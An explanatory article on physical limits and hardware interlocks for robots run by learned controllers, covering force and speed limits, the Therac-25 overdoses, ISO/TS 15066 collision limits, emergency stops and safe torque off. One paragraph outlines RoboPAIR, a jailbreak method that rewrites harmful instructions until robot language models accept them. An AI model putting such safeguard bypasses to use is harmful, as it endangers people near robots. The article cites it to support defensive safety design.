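# Physical limits and hardware interlocks on machines run by learned controllers

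## What a physical barrier is, and why software checks are not enough

A physical barrier on an automatic machine is a device or feature that limits force, speed, travel, energy or dose even when the machine's software is wrong. Examples include a steel block at the end of a robot's rail and a fuse in a heater's power supply. Engineers fitted such devices to presses, lifts and boilers long before computers ran them. These devices have a new use now that neural networks steer some robots and drones.

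A neural network that controls a machine is a learned controller, a control program whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Nobody can tell from the network's numerical weights what it will command in every situation, so an unforeseen command is always possible. A command has no physical effect until it reaches an actuator, such as a motor, valve, heater or pump, which carries it out. One common kind of barrier is an interlock, which blocks or stops an action unless a stated condition holds. For example, an interlock can prevent a press from closing while its guard is open. When a barrier acts, it should leave the machine in a safe state, one in which it should harm nobody. This often means standing still with the power off, but not always. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned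 models, gives the example of a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride and may fall.

### From command to force

Take a robot arm reaching for a cup. Cameras and joint encoders (sensors that measure the angle of each joint) supply an observation, and the learned controller turns it into an action, often a target angle for each joint. A low-level controller then compares target and measurement many times a second and works out how hard the motor should push. In a common form that Gao and colleagues describe, it behaves like a spring with a damper:

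torque = K × (target angle − measured angle) + B × (target speed − measured speed) + f

Here K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring, B the damping, and f a correction for gravity, friction or contact. If K is 100 newton-metres per radian, a target 0.1 radian ahead of the arm makes the first term contribute 10 newton-metres to the requested torque, and a badly wrong target 2 radians away makes it contribute 200. The drive, the electronics that feed the motor, converts the request into current. The motor's torque rises roughly in proportion to that current, and a gear transmits it to the arm, which pushes against the cup or somebody's hand.

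Programmers have usually written the low-level controller by hand, but that is changing. In January 2026, the humanoid-robot maker Figure announced a learned whole-body controller that replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ (*Introducing Helix 02*). It runs 1,000 times a second, beneath another network that issues movements 200 times a second, according to eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy*. Either network in such a robot can produce an unforeseen output, and no person could review it before the motors act.

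A designer can put a limit almost anywhere on this path. Code can clip the target angle or cap the torque that the low-level controller requests. The drive can cap the current, and a switch or fuse can cut the power. Further along the path, a weak motor or slipping clutch caps the force, a steel stop caps the travel, and a fence keeps people out of reach. Each limit protects only against faults upstream of it. Clipping the target angle protects against a network that requests an impossible pose, but not against a sign error in the low-level controller that drives the joint away from a reasonable target. Limits near the end of the path therefore cover more faults, but they adapt less to the situation, since a steel stop allows the same reach in an empty room as beside a child.

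### The test of independence

We can sort these limits by whether they would still hold if every line of the controller's software were wrong. This test has to assume the worst case, in which the program sends the most harmful command at the worst moment and overwrites any setting it can change.

A mechanical stop is a physical barrier because the steel halts the machine's arm at the same angle whatever the program commands. It can still fail mechanically, so it has to withstand the motor's full torque and an impact at full speed, and someone has to keep its bolts tight.

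A limit on motor current set in firmware (the software stored inside a device) only partly qualifies as a physical barrier. Gao and colleagues describe a layout in which one processor runs the learned policy, a separate microcontroller checks its setpoints, and the motor drives control the current. A limit set in the drive would remain in place during any fault in the learned controller, provided the main computer cannot change it. Some drives, however, accept new settings over the same cable that carries the commands, so a faulty program could raise the limit and then exceed it. Designers can prevent this by locking the setting. A fault in the drive's own firmware may also remove the limit, and to guard against that, designers need something like a power supply too small to deliver a dangerous current.

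A software clamp can fail even when it is called a hardware safety layer. UniLab's *Hardware Safety Layers*, a page of instructions for moving trained controllers onto real robots, lists checks that belong between the network and the motor driver. They reject values that are not numbers, clamp joint targets to a permitted range, limit how fast a target may change, and react if new commands stop arriving. The checks are C++ code that runs on the robot's own computer and reads its joint limits from a configuration file. Only the operator's red button, which disables motor torque, bypasses that code to reach the driver. The checks are worth having, since they are short and an engineer can test them by feeding in a bad value, as UniLab recommends. They guard against bad output from the network, but not against an error in the clamping code, a wrong limit in the configuration file or a frozen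 computer.

When a model is trained to refuse dangerous requests, the limit is part of the same network it is meant to limit. Developers can also penalise harmful actions during training, but Gao and colleagues explain that this doesn't guarantee safety. The usual method bounds the expected cost over a whole episode, so a robot can stay within the bound on average and still strike someone on a particular run. Refusals can also be bypassed. The survey describes RoboPAIR, a method that rewrites harmful instructions until a robot's language model accepts them. Its developers tested it on a self-driving model, a wheeled robot running GPT-4o and a commercial four-legged robot, and success rates often reached 100%. Newer models may well refuse more reliably, which is useful but doesn't change the result of the test, because the limit is still part of the network.

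### Control barrier functions are not physical barriers

Robotics has a well-known technique whose name invites confusion. A control barrier function is a mathematical condition that a computer evaluates. The engineer chooses a function b of the machine's state that is zero or positive wherever the machine is safe, and then permits only commands that satisfy

db/dt ≥ −κ(b)

where κ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. In words, the margin of safety may shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out. A program called a safety filter takes the learned controller's command and, if it breaks the condition, substitutes the nearest command that satisfies it.

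Suppose b is a robot's distance from a wall and the command is its speed towards the wall. If κ(b) is 2b, with distance in metres and time in seconds, the filter permits 1 metre per second at half a metre, 0.2 at ten centimetres and zero at the wall. This is better than a plain limit on position, because a robot can be within that limit but already moving too fast to stop. The mathematics is sound, but it depends on conditions that Gao and colleagues list: the machine must start in a safe state, the model of its motion must be right, the motors must be capable of the correction, and the computation must finish in time. If the camera overestimates the distance by ten centimetres, every inequality will be satisfied and the filter will still let the robot hit the wall at 0.2 metres per second.

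A control barrier function is a physical barrier only to the extent that separate hardware enforces it. If it runs on the same computer as the network, it is another software check. It can keep working when the learned controller fails if it has its own processor, sensors and power, and the authority to override the controller's commands. The same is true of the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over from a complex one. Separate processors alone are not enough, because a fault in a shared power supply or position estimate can disable both the network and its safeguard.

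### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, massively overdosed six people. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits, regulators' files and correspondence.

The machine accelerated electrons into a beam. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the electrons to a safe concentration before they reached the patient. For deeper tumours, the beam struck a target to produce X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter evened out. The filter absorbed so much that X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater than electron treatment did. A turntable carried the magnets, the target and the filter. It also had a third position, with a mirror and a lamp to show where the beam would fall, in which the beam was supposed to stay off. The basic hazard of the design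 was that the beam could run at the X-ray current with the turntable in the wrong position.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and the French company CGR developed two earlier machines together, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. The computers in these machines only added convenience to hardware that could run without them, and both machines kept the industry's standard interlocks. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the scanning of the electron beam. When AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer, it decided not to duplicate all of these hardware protections and replaced many interlocks with software checks. In its safety analysis of March 1983, AECL excluded programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the figure.

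A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, the rad being a unit of absorbed radiation, and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of those who receive it. The six patients received far more, though over small areas:

| Date and place | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of her arm and shoulder |
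| 26 July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Died of her cancer in November; the overdose had destroyed her hip |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower than in 1987 | Survived with scarring and minor disability |
| 21 March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysis; died five months later |
| 11 April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000, from AECL's later simulation | Died three weeks later |
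| 17 January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died in April of complications |

The operators had little chance of noticing the overdoses. At Hamilton the machine shut down after five seconds and displayed "no dose", so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and kept doing so until the machine locked after the fifth pause. In the first Tyler accident, the display showed that only 6 of 202 units had been delivered, because the chambers that measured the beam had saturated and were reading low.

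AECL blamed a faulty microswitch for the Hamilton overdose, although it could not reproduce the fault. It changed the switch logic and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent sensor for the turntable in September 1985, and the Canadian regulator requested one in November. AECL did not install one then, and four more overdoses followed.

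Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, found the first software fault by working with the operator to repeat exactly what she had typed. She had entered "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons within about eight seconds. The machine needed those eight seconds to set its bending magnets, and because of a flaw in the delay routine, the program checked for edits only at the start. One part of the program therefore kept the beam settings for X-rays while another part, running at the same time, moved the turntable to the electron position, and the software did not check that the two matched.

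The second Yakima accident had a different cause. A set-up routine added one to a stored number on each pass, and the program checked the turntable only if that number was not zero. The number occupied a single byte, which holds at most 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" when the number was zero and the mirror was still in the beam's path. The causes of the first three overdoses remain uncertain, though an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought the same fault had probably caused the one at Hamilton.

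The Therac-20 also contained the Tyler fault. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on one, fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week when a new class arrived, then stopped tripping for months. After the Tyler deaths, the physicist Frank Borger traced the trips to the same editing error. The Therac-20's independent circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so the bug only blew fuses in Chicago, while on the Therac-25 in Texas it killed two people. The two machines differed in other ways, but accident records seldom offer a closer comparison.

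AECL's early corrections leaned heavily on software. After the second Yakima overdose a senior FDA official wrote that he was "not convinced that there are not other software glitches", and the agency required a hardware interlock on the turntable. The final plan of July 1987 included these changes:

- A single-pulse shutdown circuit stopped the beam after one pulse above a fixed threshold, independently of the software. The old arrangement had needed three high readings in a row, which took 300 milliseconds.
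- A potentiometer, a variable resistor whose voltage follows the angle of a shaft, gave a separate reading of the turntable's position.
- Interlocking prevented the beam from starting with the turntable at the mirror or between positions.

In AECL's first description, the shutdown circuit took its signal from the same kind of beam-measuring chambers that had saturated in the accidents. The potentiometer is a good addition because it measures something else.

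The Therac-25 case is strong evidence that a hardware interlock can contain a software fault nobody has found. It is much weaker evidence about learned controllers. One programmer wrote the Therac-25's code by hand, and investigators could eventually point to the faulty lines, which a neural network does not have. The danger was also easy to state in advance as a combination of beam current and turntable position, while few of a kitchen robot's hazards can be stated so simply. Leveson and Turner count the missing interlocks as one cause among several, alongside poor follow-up of incidents and misplaced trust in risk figures. They add that coding errors are unusual in computer-related accidents, most of which come from flawed requirements, where the program does what its designers specified but the specification is wrong. An interlock based on the same misunderstanding of the danger would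 not prevent such an accident.

The industry did not fully learn the lesson. In *The Therac-25*, a review of practice thirty years later, Leveson (2017) found that software was still often replacing hardware interlocks in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons, and that software often controlled the hardware backups that remained. If that software is part of the controller, the backup is not independent of the controller, even though it uses hardware.

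## Limits built into the body and the drive

The barriers that most easily pass the test of independence contain no software. Each limits one or two physical quantities, which reduces the machine's performance.

| Part | What it bounds | What fixes the bound | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small motor, low gear ratio | Steady force; the mass felt in a collision | Motor size, gear ratio | Less payload, or a heavier motor |
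| Hardware current limit | Motor torque | A resistor and a simple circuit | Less acceleration |
| Fuse | Sustained current, and so heat | The metal strip that melts | A halt until someone replaces it |
| Slip clutch | Torque at the joint | The spring that clamps its plates | Lost position after each slip |
| Spring in the joint | How fast force builds up | Stiffness of the spring | Slower, less precise movement |
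| Mechanical end stop | Travel | Where the block sits | Lost reach |
| Pressure-relief valve | Pressure, and so piston force | The spring that holds it shut | Less lifting force, wasted heat |
| Padding | Peak force in a knock | Softness and thickness | Bulk |

### Weak motors and light drives

A gearbox with a ratio of 100:1 makes an arm turn 100 times more slowly than its motor and push with up to 100 times the torque. It also multiplies the inertia of the motor's spinning rotor (its resistance to a change of speed) by the square of the ratio. A rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² therefore adds 1 kg·m² at the joint, and a person whom the arm strikes half a metre from that joint feels an extra 4 kilograms. With a 10:1 gearbox the extra mass is only 40 grams, but the motor needs ten times the torque to make the arm push as hard. That motor is heavier, draws more current and has a larger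 rotor, which offsets part of the reduction in inertia.

Some engineers look for a compromise. *Torque-sensorless control of a high-ratio, backdrivable Wolfrom-gearbox for safe human-centered robotics* concerns a high-ratio gearbox that an outside force can still turn backwards, so a person could push the arm away. *Preliminary investigation of the design space of geared magnetorheological actuators* explores drives that transmit torque through a fluid that stiffens in a magnetic field. This can isolate the arm from much of the rotor's inertia.

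A weak motor limits how hard an arm can push steadily, but not how much energy the arm can build up before it hits something. A motor delivering 20 watts for half a second can give the arm 10 joules, about what a one-kilogram bag of sugar gains by falling a metre. The designer therefore needs to limit speed as well, and the supply voltage does this roughly. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply, and near top speed too little voltage remains to drive much current. This speed limit needs a margin because some drives can raise it by weakening the motor's magnetic field, and gravity can pull a falling arm past it.

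Because torque rises with current, a limit on current also limits torque. In the hardware version, the motor current flows through a small resistor, and a circuit that runs no software briefly cuts the drive's output whenever the voltage across that resistor passes a fixed threshold. With a motor that gives 0.1 newton-metres per ampere, a 50:1 gearbox and a limit of 4 amperes, the joint can produce at most 20 newton-metres, or 40 newtons half a metre from the joint. A fuse is far slower because it has to melt. A 10-ampere fuse may carry 15 amperes for a minute or more, which is fast enough to protect a cable but much too slow to protect a hand. Fuses suit heaters and batteries, where the danger builds up slowly.

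### Clutches, springs, stops and valves

A slip clutch connects the gearbox to the arm by friction. It slips at a torque equal to the product of the friction coefficient, the clamping force, the effective radius of the plates and the number of rubbing surfaces. A technician can set this torque by tightening the spring that clamps the plates. When the arm hits something hard enough, the clutch slips, and the rotor can then pass on no more than the slipping torque.

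The clutch can't be set to slip at less torque than the job needs. An arm holding 2 kilograms half a metre out needs about 10 newton-metres to keep the load up, and perhaps 15 to move it briskly. If that arm comes down on someone, the clutch's 15 newton-metres and the weight of the load act together, and the person feels about 50 newtons, not counting the arm's own weight. Wear, oil and heat change the friction, so the clutch needs occasional testing. After it slips, a sensor on the motor no longer gives the arm's true angle.

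A series elastic actuator has a spring between the motor and the load. The robot can still push as hard as its motor allows, but the spring has to wind up first, so the force rises more slowly and the rotor's inertia contributes less to the initial impact. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) mentions several sprung joints, including one with a damper and another with variable stiffness. A soft joint tends to oscillate and is hard to position precisely. Its spring also stores energy, which can fling the arm forward when an obstacle gives way. A spring with a stiffness of 200 newton-metres per radian, wound up to 50 newton-metres, holds 6.25 joules.

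The force on an end stop depends on how far the stop yields. Suppose a 10-kilogram carriage arrives at 1 metre per second with its motor still pushing at 200 newtons. A rubber bumper that behaves like a simple spring and yields by 10 millimetres takes a peak force of 1,400 newtons. A steel block that yields by 1 millimetre takes more than 10,000 newtons, so designers put rubber in front of the steel.

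On machines that run on compressed air or oil, a relief valve caps the force by limiting the pressure. At 5 bar, a piston with an area of 3 square centimetres pushes with 150 newtons. If the valve is set to that pressure, no command can raise the force further for long, provided the valve can pass everything the pump delivers. If the valve is too small, the pressure will keep rising even after it opens.

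### How fast a robot may hit someone

These parts mostly cap how hard a machine can push once it touches a person. The force of a collision also depends on how much mass is moving and how fast. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people without a fence, which includes a method for calculating a permitted speed. The same limits are now in ISO 10218-2:2025, the revised standard for industrial robot installations, which the European Union recognised under its machinery law on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*.

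The method models the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot's effective mass, m_R, is the mass the person feels at the point of contact. The body part is at rest and has an effective mass m_H. The spring, of stiffness k, represents the flesh between them. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a critical review of the limits, sets out the steps.

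The robot arrives at speed v. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and at that moment the force on the flesh is greatest. Momentum gives the shared speed:

v* = m_R·v / (m_R + m_H)

The kinetic energy was ½·m_R·v² before contact and is now ½·(m_R + m_H)·v*². The difference has gone into the spring:

energy transferred = ½·μ·v², where μ = m_R·m_H / (m_R + m_H)

A spring that pushes back with force F holds F²/2k. If F is the largest force the body part may bear, then setting the two energies equal gives the greatest permitted speed:

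v_max = F / √(μk)

For the robot's mass, the specification uses half the mass of the moving parts plus the payload. An arm with 8 kilograms of moving parts and a 1-kilogram load therefore counts as 5 kilograms. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi reprint the published values for the body, which give these results:

| | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Effective mass m_H | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| Stiffness k | 75 N/mm | 25 N/mm |
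| Reduced mass μ | 0.54 kg | 4.44 kg |
| Permitted force, sustained / brief | 140 / 280 N | 140 / 280 N |
| Energy the tissue may store, brief contact | 0.52 J | 1.57 J |
| Permitted speed, using the sustained force | 0.70 m/s | 0.42 m/s |
| Permitted speed, using the brief force | 1.40 m/s | 0.84 m/s |

The permitted energy is three times as high for the chest as for the hand, yet the robot has to approach the chest more slowly. A free hand is light and moves away when struck, while the torso hardly moves. For the same reason, doubling the robot mass m_R to 10 kilograms lowers the permitted speed by a quarter for the chest but by only 3% for the hand.

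The formula also shows that padding raises the permitted speed. Foam with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, in front of a hand with a stiffness of 75, makes a combined spring of about 19, which doubles the permitted speed to 2.8 metres per second. At 280 newtons, though, the foam has to compress by 11 millimetres. A thinner layer flattens completely before the force reaches that level, and the stiffness rises back to 75.

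The formula gives a maximum speed but does not enforce it. Low mass, padding and a low-voltage supply can provide part of the protection physically, but many proposals rely on the controller. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi use software to make an arm respond to a push as though it were lighter, and then let it move faster. If that software fails, the arm hits at the higher speed with its full mass. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, give the controller an energy budget that every movement draws on. Energy is the right quantity to limit, but this limit is also enforced only in software.

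### Where the permitted forces come from

The limits are meant to prevent pain. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* that accurate data on mild injuries do not exist, partly because the experiments would be unethical, and that pain begins at lower loads than injury does. Researchers at the University of Mainz therefore pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body until the pressure began to hurt. Because tissue tolerates brief loads better, the specification doubles the limits for contacts shorter than half a second, except on the head and face.

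The force limits have less evidence behind them than this history suggests. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022), only the pressure limits come from the Mainz tests, and the force limits are provisional estimates from older literature. The pressure limits correspond to the 75th percentile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, so about three in four of them would feel some pain at the limit.

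Behrens and colleagues ran their own tests on 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body. They used a hand-cranked press for pinching and a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms for impacts, and raised the load until the volunteer reported slight pain. Nobody was injured. On average, the impact limits they derived were 1.8 times the pinching limits for force and 2.8 times for pressure, so doubling the pinching limit to estimate the impact limit is about right for force and cautious for pressure. But the ratio varied a good deal from place to place, and for force it was sometimes as low as 1.1.

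For a brief blow to the chest, they propose a limit of 110 newtons instead of 280, which would cut the permitted speed of the 5-kilogram robot in the worked example from 0.84 to 0.33 metres per second. For the back of the hand they propose 250 newtons, which would change little.

Other studies also found pain below the official limits. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 40 men in their twenties. At the breastbone, the 75th percentile was 50 newtons for the onset of pain and 235 for the most the men could bear, while the official limit is 140. The official limits lay between those two levels at nearly every place. Because they saw only minor marks on the skin, Han and colleagues argue for basing limits on bearable pain, so that robots can work faster. The study is weak support for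 such a change, because it tested only healthy young men who could stop whenever they liked.

Measured pain thresholds also depend on how the laboratory holds the body. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, struck 37 men on the upper arm and thigh with a 13-kilogram pendulum, leaving the limbs free to move. With a broad cylinder, the 75th percentile of the upper-arm threshold was 272 newtons, close to the official limit of 300. Behrens and colleagues had found 115 newtons, but they strapped the arm in place and used a smaller contact surface.

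Pain is still a cautious measure for preventing injury. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling takes roughly three times the force that first causes pain. If that holds for the chest, blunt injury would begin at around 330 newtons, a little above the official limit for a brief blow. None of these studies tested children or people past working age, who would also be near a household robot.

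### Limits that are too strict and limits that are too lax

Zanella and colleagues calculated what the method's assumptions do to the speed of a real arm, the Franka Emika Panda. Their starting point was the average permitted speed when the body part is free to move and the calculation uses the arm's actual effective mass, which changes with its posture and direction of motion. They then substituted the specification's fixed mass, and finally assumed that the robot might also trap the person against something. Their percentages work out to these speeds in metres per second:

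| Body part | Actual mass, free to move | Fixed mass, free to move | Fixed mass, possibly trapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 2.21 | 1.99 | 0.31 |
| Chest | 1.55 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Face | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The hand speeds imply a permitted force of about 400 newtons, not 280, so they can be compared with each other but not with the worked example.

The fixed mass usually makes the limit too strict. Near the chest, it cuts the robot's permitted speed by nearly half, although in some postures the real mass is larger than the formula gives and the limit is then too lax. A robot that can't detect which body part it might hit has to stay within the limit for the face everywhere. Combined with the fixed mass and the possibility of trapping, this restricts it to 0.10 metres per second, 5% of the speed that would be safe near a free hand. Cameras could recover much of the lost speed, but safety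 would then depend on them.

The specification's most serious laxity is in its treatment of trapped hands. It lowers the permitted force but leaves the hand's effective mass at 0.6 kilograms, as though the hand could still recoil. A hand pinned to a table can't recoil, so its effective mass is practically infinite and μ equals the mass of the robot. For the 5-kilogram robot, the permitted speed is then 140/√(5 × 75,000), or 0.23 metres per second, compared with 0.70 by the specification's method. At 0.70, the robot carries nine times the energy the tissue is permitted to store. Because the motor keeps pushing on the trapped hand after the impact, the robot also needs a current limit or a slip clutch.

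Critics also disagree about the specification's assumption that the collision is fully inelastic, meaning that the robot and the body part do not bounce apart. Benzi and colleagues call this highly conservative. Zanella and colleagues reply that it makes no difference, because the force peaks at the moment of greatest compression, before any bounce. They are right within the two-mass model, but that model leaves out the fact that real flesh resists more when it is compressed quickly.

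*An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, October 2026) adds that a limit on impact energy doesn't cover sustained contact. An exoskeleton or a robot that lifts patients may never strike anyone, but it can still strain a person's joint over an hour.

### Why a sharp tool defeats a force limit

Pressure is force divided by area. If a robot presses on a hand with the permitted 140 newtons over one square centimetre, the pressure is 140 newtons per square centimetre, below the official limits of 190 to 300 for various parts of the hand. Through a screwdriver tip of one square millimetre, the same force produces 14,000 newtons per square centimetre. To stay at 200 on that tip, the robot could press with only 2 newtons, about the weight of an apple. Even if the permitted pressure were doubled for brief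 contact, the formula would limit the 5-kilogram robot to 2 centimetres per second.

Applying the pressure limits to a point is doubtful, because the Mainz researchers measured them with a block 14 millimetres square with rounded edges. Even much milder changes of shape matter. In 2024 tests by Han and colleagues, the 75th percentile for the upper arm fell from 272 to 168 newtons when they replaced their cylinder with a wedge with an edge radius of 5 millimetres.

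Pressure alone doesn't predict pain well either. For *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (2026), Lucas, Behrens and colleagues pressed square blocks of three sizes against the arms and hands of 11 men. Just above the elbow, pain began on average at 20 newtons with the 7-millimetre block, 64 with the 14-millimetre and 32 with the 24-millimetre. If pain depended only on pressure, the largest block would have needed the most force. The sample is small and the researchers can't yet explain the result, but it casts some doubt on Zanella and colleagues' claim that doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed.

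To study cuts and punctures, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues dropped a wedge, a pointed corner and a thin sheet onto pigs' dew claws in 351 tests and onto chicken drumsticks in 117 (*Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, 2024). They varied the mass and speed and examined the skin, muscle and bone for damage. Because slaughterhouses treat pigskin with heat, which toughens it, they used the thinner chicken skin as a second reference. They aim to produce a table that gives engineers the permitted speed for a given tool and mass. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) uses pigs' feet on a pendulum to extend the approach to hands that are free to recoil, and finds that the likelihood of injury differs between the fingers and the back of the hand.

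To show how such a table would work, Kirschner and colleagues chose a posture in which an arm with a screwdriver had an effective mass of only 1.5 kilograms. That lowers the energy of a slip, but a learned controller may choose a different posture. A spring-loaded sleeve that covers the tip until it meets the screw protects the hand in any posture, provided the sleeve is blunt and its spring is weak.

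## Cutting the power: emergency stops, drive shut-off, brakes and watchdogs

A weak motor or a slip clutch limits the harm a bad command can do, but the machine keeps executing the command. Stopping the movement requires cutting power to the actuators. The traditional way to do this is a circuit in which pressing a red button opens a switch in the motor's power supply.

### An emergency stop, step by step

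The emergency-stop button has two separate contacts, each carrying a small current, and the machine can run only while both currents flow. Pressing the button stops the machine by forcing both contacts open. A broken wire also stops it, because it interrupts a current. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* describes arms that lose power immediately if one wire of the emergency-stop circuit is cut.

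Both currents run to a safety relay, which compares them. If one contact sticks, the other still stops the machine, and the relay blocks a restart because only one current has stopped.

The relay controls two contactors, heavy switches that an electromagnet holds closed and a spring opens. They are wired in series in the motor's supply, so either one can disconnect the motor. Contactors sometimes weld shut because they interrupt large currents. Each therefore has a small feedback contact, mechanically linked to the main contacts, that closes only when they have opened. In a circuit from the manual *Example Applications*, power returns only if the emergency stop button is unlocked, both feedback contacts are closed, and someone has pressed and released the start button. Requiring the release prevents a jammed start button from restarting the machine.

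An ordinary programmable controller operates the contactors in that circuit, but they can close only after the safety module has switched on their 24-volt supply. A faulty program can therefore turn the motor off, but can't turn it back on after an emergency stop.

The button also latches, meaning it stays down until someone deliberately releases it. Without a latch, a controller still sending its last command would move the arm again as soon as the person let go. The international standard for emergency stops, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires the stop to last until a manual reset, and the reset must not start the machine. The European Union's machinery regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has the same rules. It also forbids a button that can latch without triggering the stop, since such a button would look pressed while the machine ran.

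### Safe torque off

Many drives can now do the contactors' job electronically. A typical drive feeds its motor through six power transistors, which switch on and off thousands of times a second in a pattern that makes the motor's magnetic field rotate. A function called safe torque off (STO) blocks the switching signals, so the transistors stay off and the motor produces no torque. In a design from Texas Instruments (2022), the circuits that switch the transistors need two power supplies, and each of two stop inputs cuts one of them, so either input alone turns off all six transistors. SEW-Eurodrive's *STO safety concept* describes a drive that also compares its two stop channels and, if they differ, locks until someone switches its supply or its stop signals off and on again.

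The block acts between the drive's processor and the transistors, so it still works if the drive's firmware is faulty. It also responds faster than a contactor and costs less, according to Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, and it has no contacts to wear out or weld.

A contactor has the advantage of disconnecting the mains supply, which safe torque off leaves live inside the drive. The drive manual *Safe torque off function* warns technicians to isolate the drive before they work on its electrical parts. But a contactor between the mains and the drive leaves the drive's capacitors charged. A 1,000-microfarad capacitor at 560 volts holds about 157 joules, while a 10-kilogram carriage moving at 1 metre per second has only 5 joules of kinetic energy. A faulty drive could therefore keep pushing for a moment after the contactor opened. Safe torque off avoids this because it acts between the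 capacitors and the motor.

A single shorted transistor can't produce a rotating field, but according to the manual, several failing together can turn the rotor of a permanent-magnet motor by up to 180 degrees divided by its number of pole pairs. With four pole pairs, that is 45 degrees at the motor. A 100:1 gearbox reduces this to less than half a degree at the joint, but a 10:1 gearbox leaves 4.5 degrees, which moves a point on the arm half a metre from the joint by about 4 centimetres.

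### Stop categories

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three kinds of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* gives the definitions in the first three columns:

| Category | Movement | Power | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uncontrolled: the machine coasts, or a brake catches it | Goes off immediately | Faults in the drive or safety circuit; machines that stop quickly unaided |
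| 1 | The drive slows the machine to a standstill | Goes off after the standstill | Fast or heavy machines; raised loads |
| 2 | The drive slows the machine to a standstill | Stays on | Short pauses while someone is close |

In a category 0 stop without a brake, the 10-kilogram carriage, moving at 1 metre per second against 20 newtons of friction, coasts for 25 centimetres. If the motor brakes it with 200 newtons, it stops in about 2.5 centimetres, so cutting the power at once is often not the quickest way to stop.

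An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because category 2 leaves the motor able to move. If a machine needs to pause with its power on, the European regulation requires something to monitor the standstill. ISO/TS 15066 allows a robot to resume automatically after a monitored stop, as Gao and colleagues note, so nobody has to reset it manually each time a person comes and goes.

A category 1 stop relies on the drive to brake the machine. Designers usually add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the machine has stopped. The carriage needs 0.05 seconds to stop, so a designer might set the delay to 0.1 seconds. If a faulty drive accelerates the carriage with 200 newtons instead of braking it, the carriage will travel 20 centimetres in that time and be moving at 3 metres per second when the power goes off. A long delay is therefore dangerous, and the learned controller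 should have no part in the braking.

An emergency stop's wiring has to match the intended stop category. Kollmorgen's *AKD2G Controlled Stop With Brake* (2023) explains that the AKD2G drive can slow the motor and then close the brake, but that the safe-torque-off input skips these steps and disables the drive immediately. An engineer who connects the emergency stop button directly to that input gets a category 0 stop, even if the drive is configured for a controlled stop.

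### Brakes and falling loads

Once the motor stops producing torque, something else must hold a raised arm up, usually a spring-applied brake. Springs press the brake's friction surfaces together, and an electromagnet pulls them apart while the machine runs. When power is lost, the springs close the brake, so holding the arm takes no electricity.

The springs take time to act. JLCMC's *What Is a Servo Motor Brake and How Does It Work*, a supplier's guide, gives tens of milliseconds as typical, and larger brakes can take longer. A load in free fall drops ½gt² in time t, which is about 5 centimetres in 0.1 seconds. By then it is moving at 1 metre per second, and a brake that can hold twice the load needs another 5 centimetres to stop it.

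Free fall is the worst case, because a load on a geared motor also has to spin up the rotor, which slows its fall. In the previous section's example, the rotor adds inertia equivalent to 4 kilograms at the end of a half-metre arm with a 100:1 gearbox. Ignoring friction and the arm's own mass, a 2-kilogram load would then fall at a third of the normal acceleration and drop 1.6 centimetres in 0.1 seconds. With a 10:1 gearbox, it would drop almost 5 centimetres, nearly as far as in free fall, so the drive with less inertia is gentler in a collision but lets its load fall further. A category 1 stop avoids the drop if the drive holds the load until the brake has closed.

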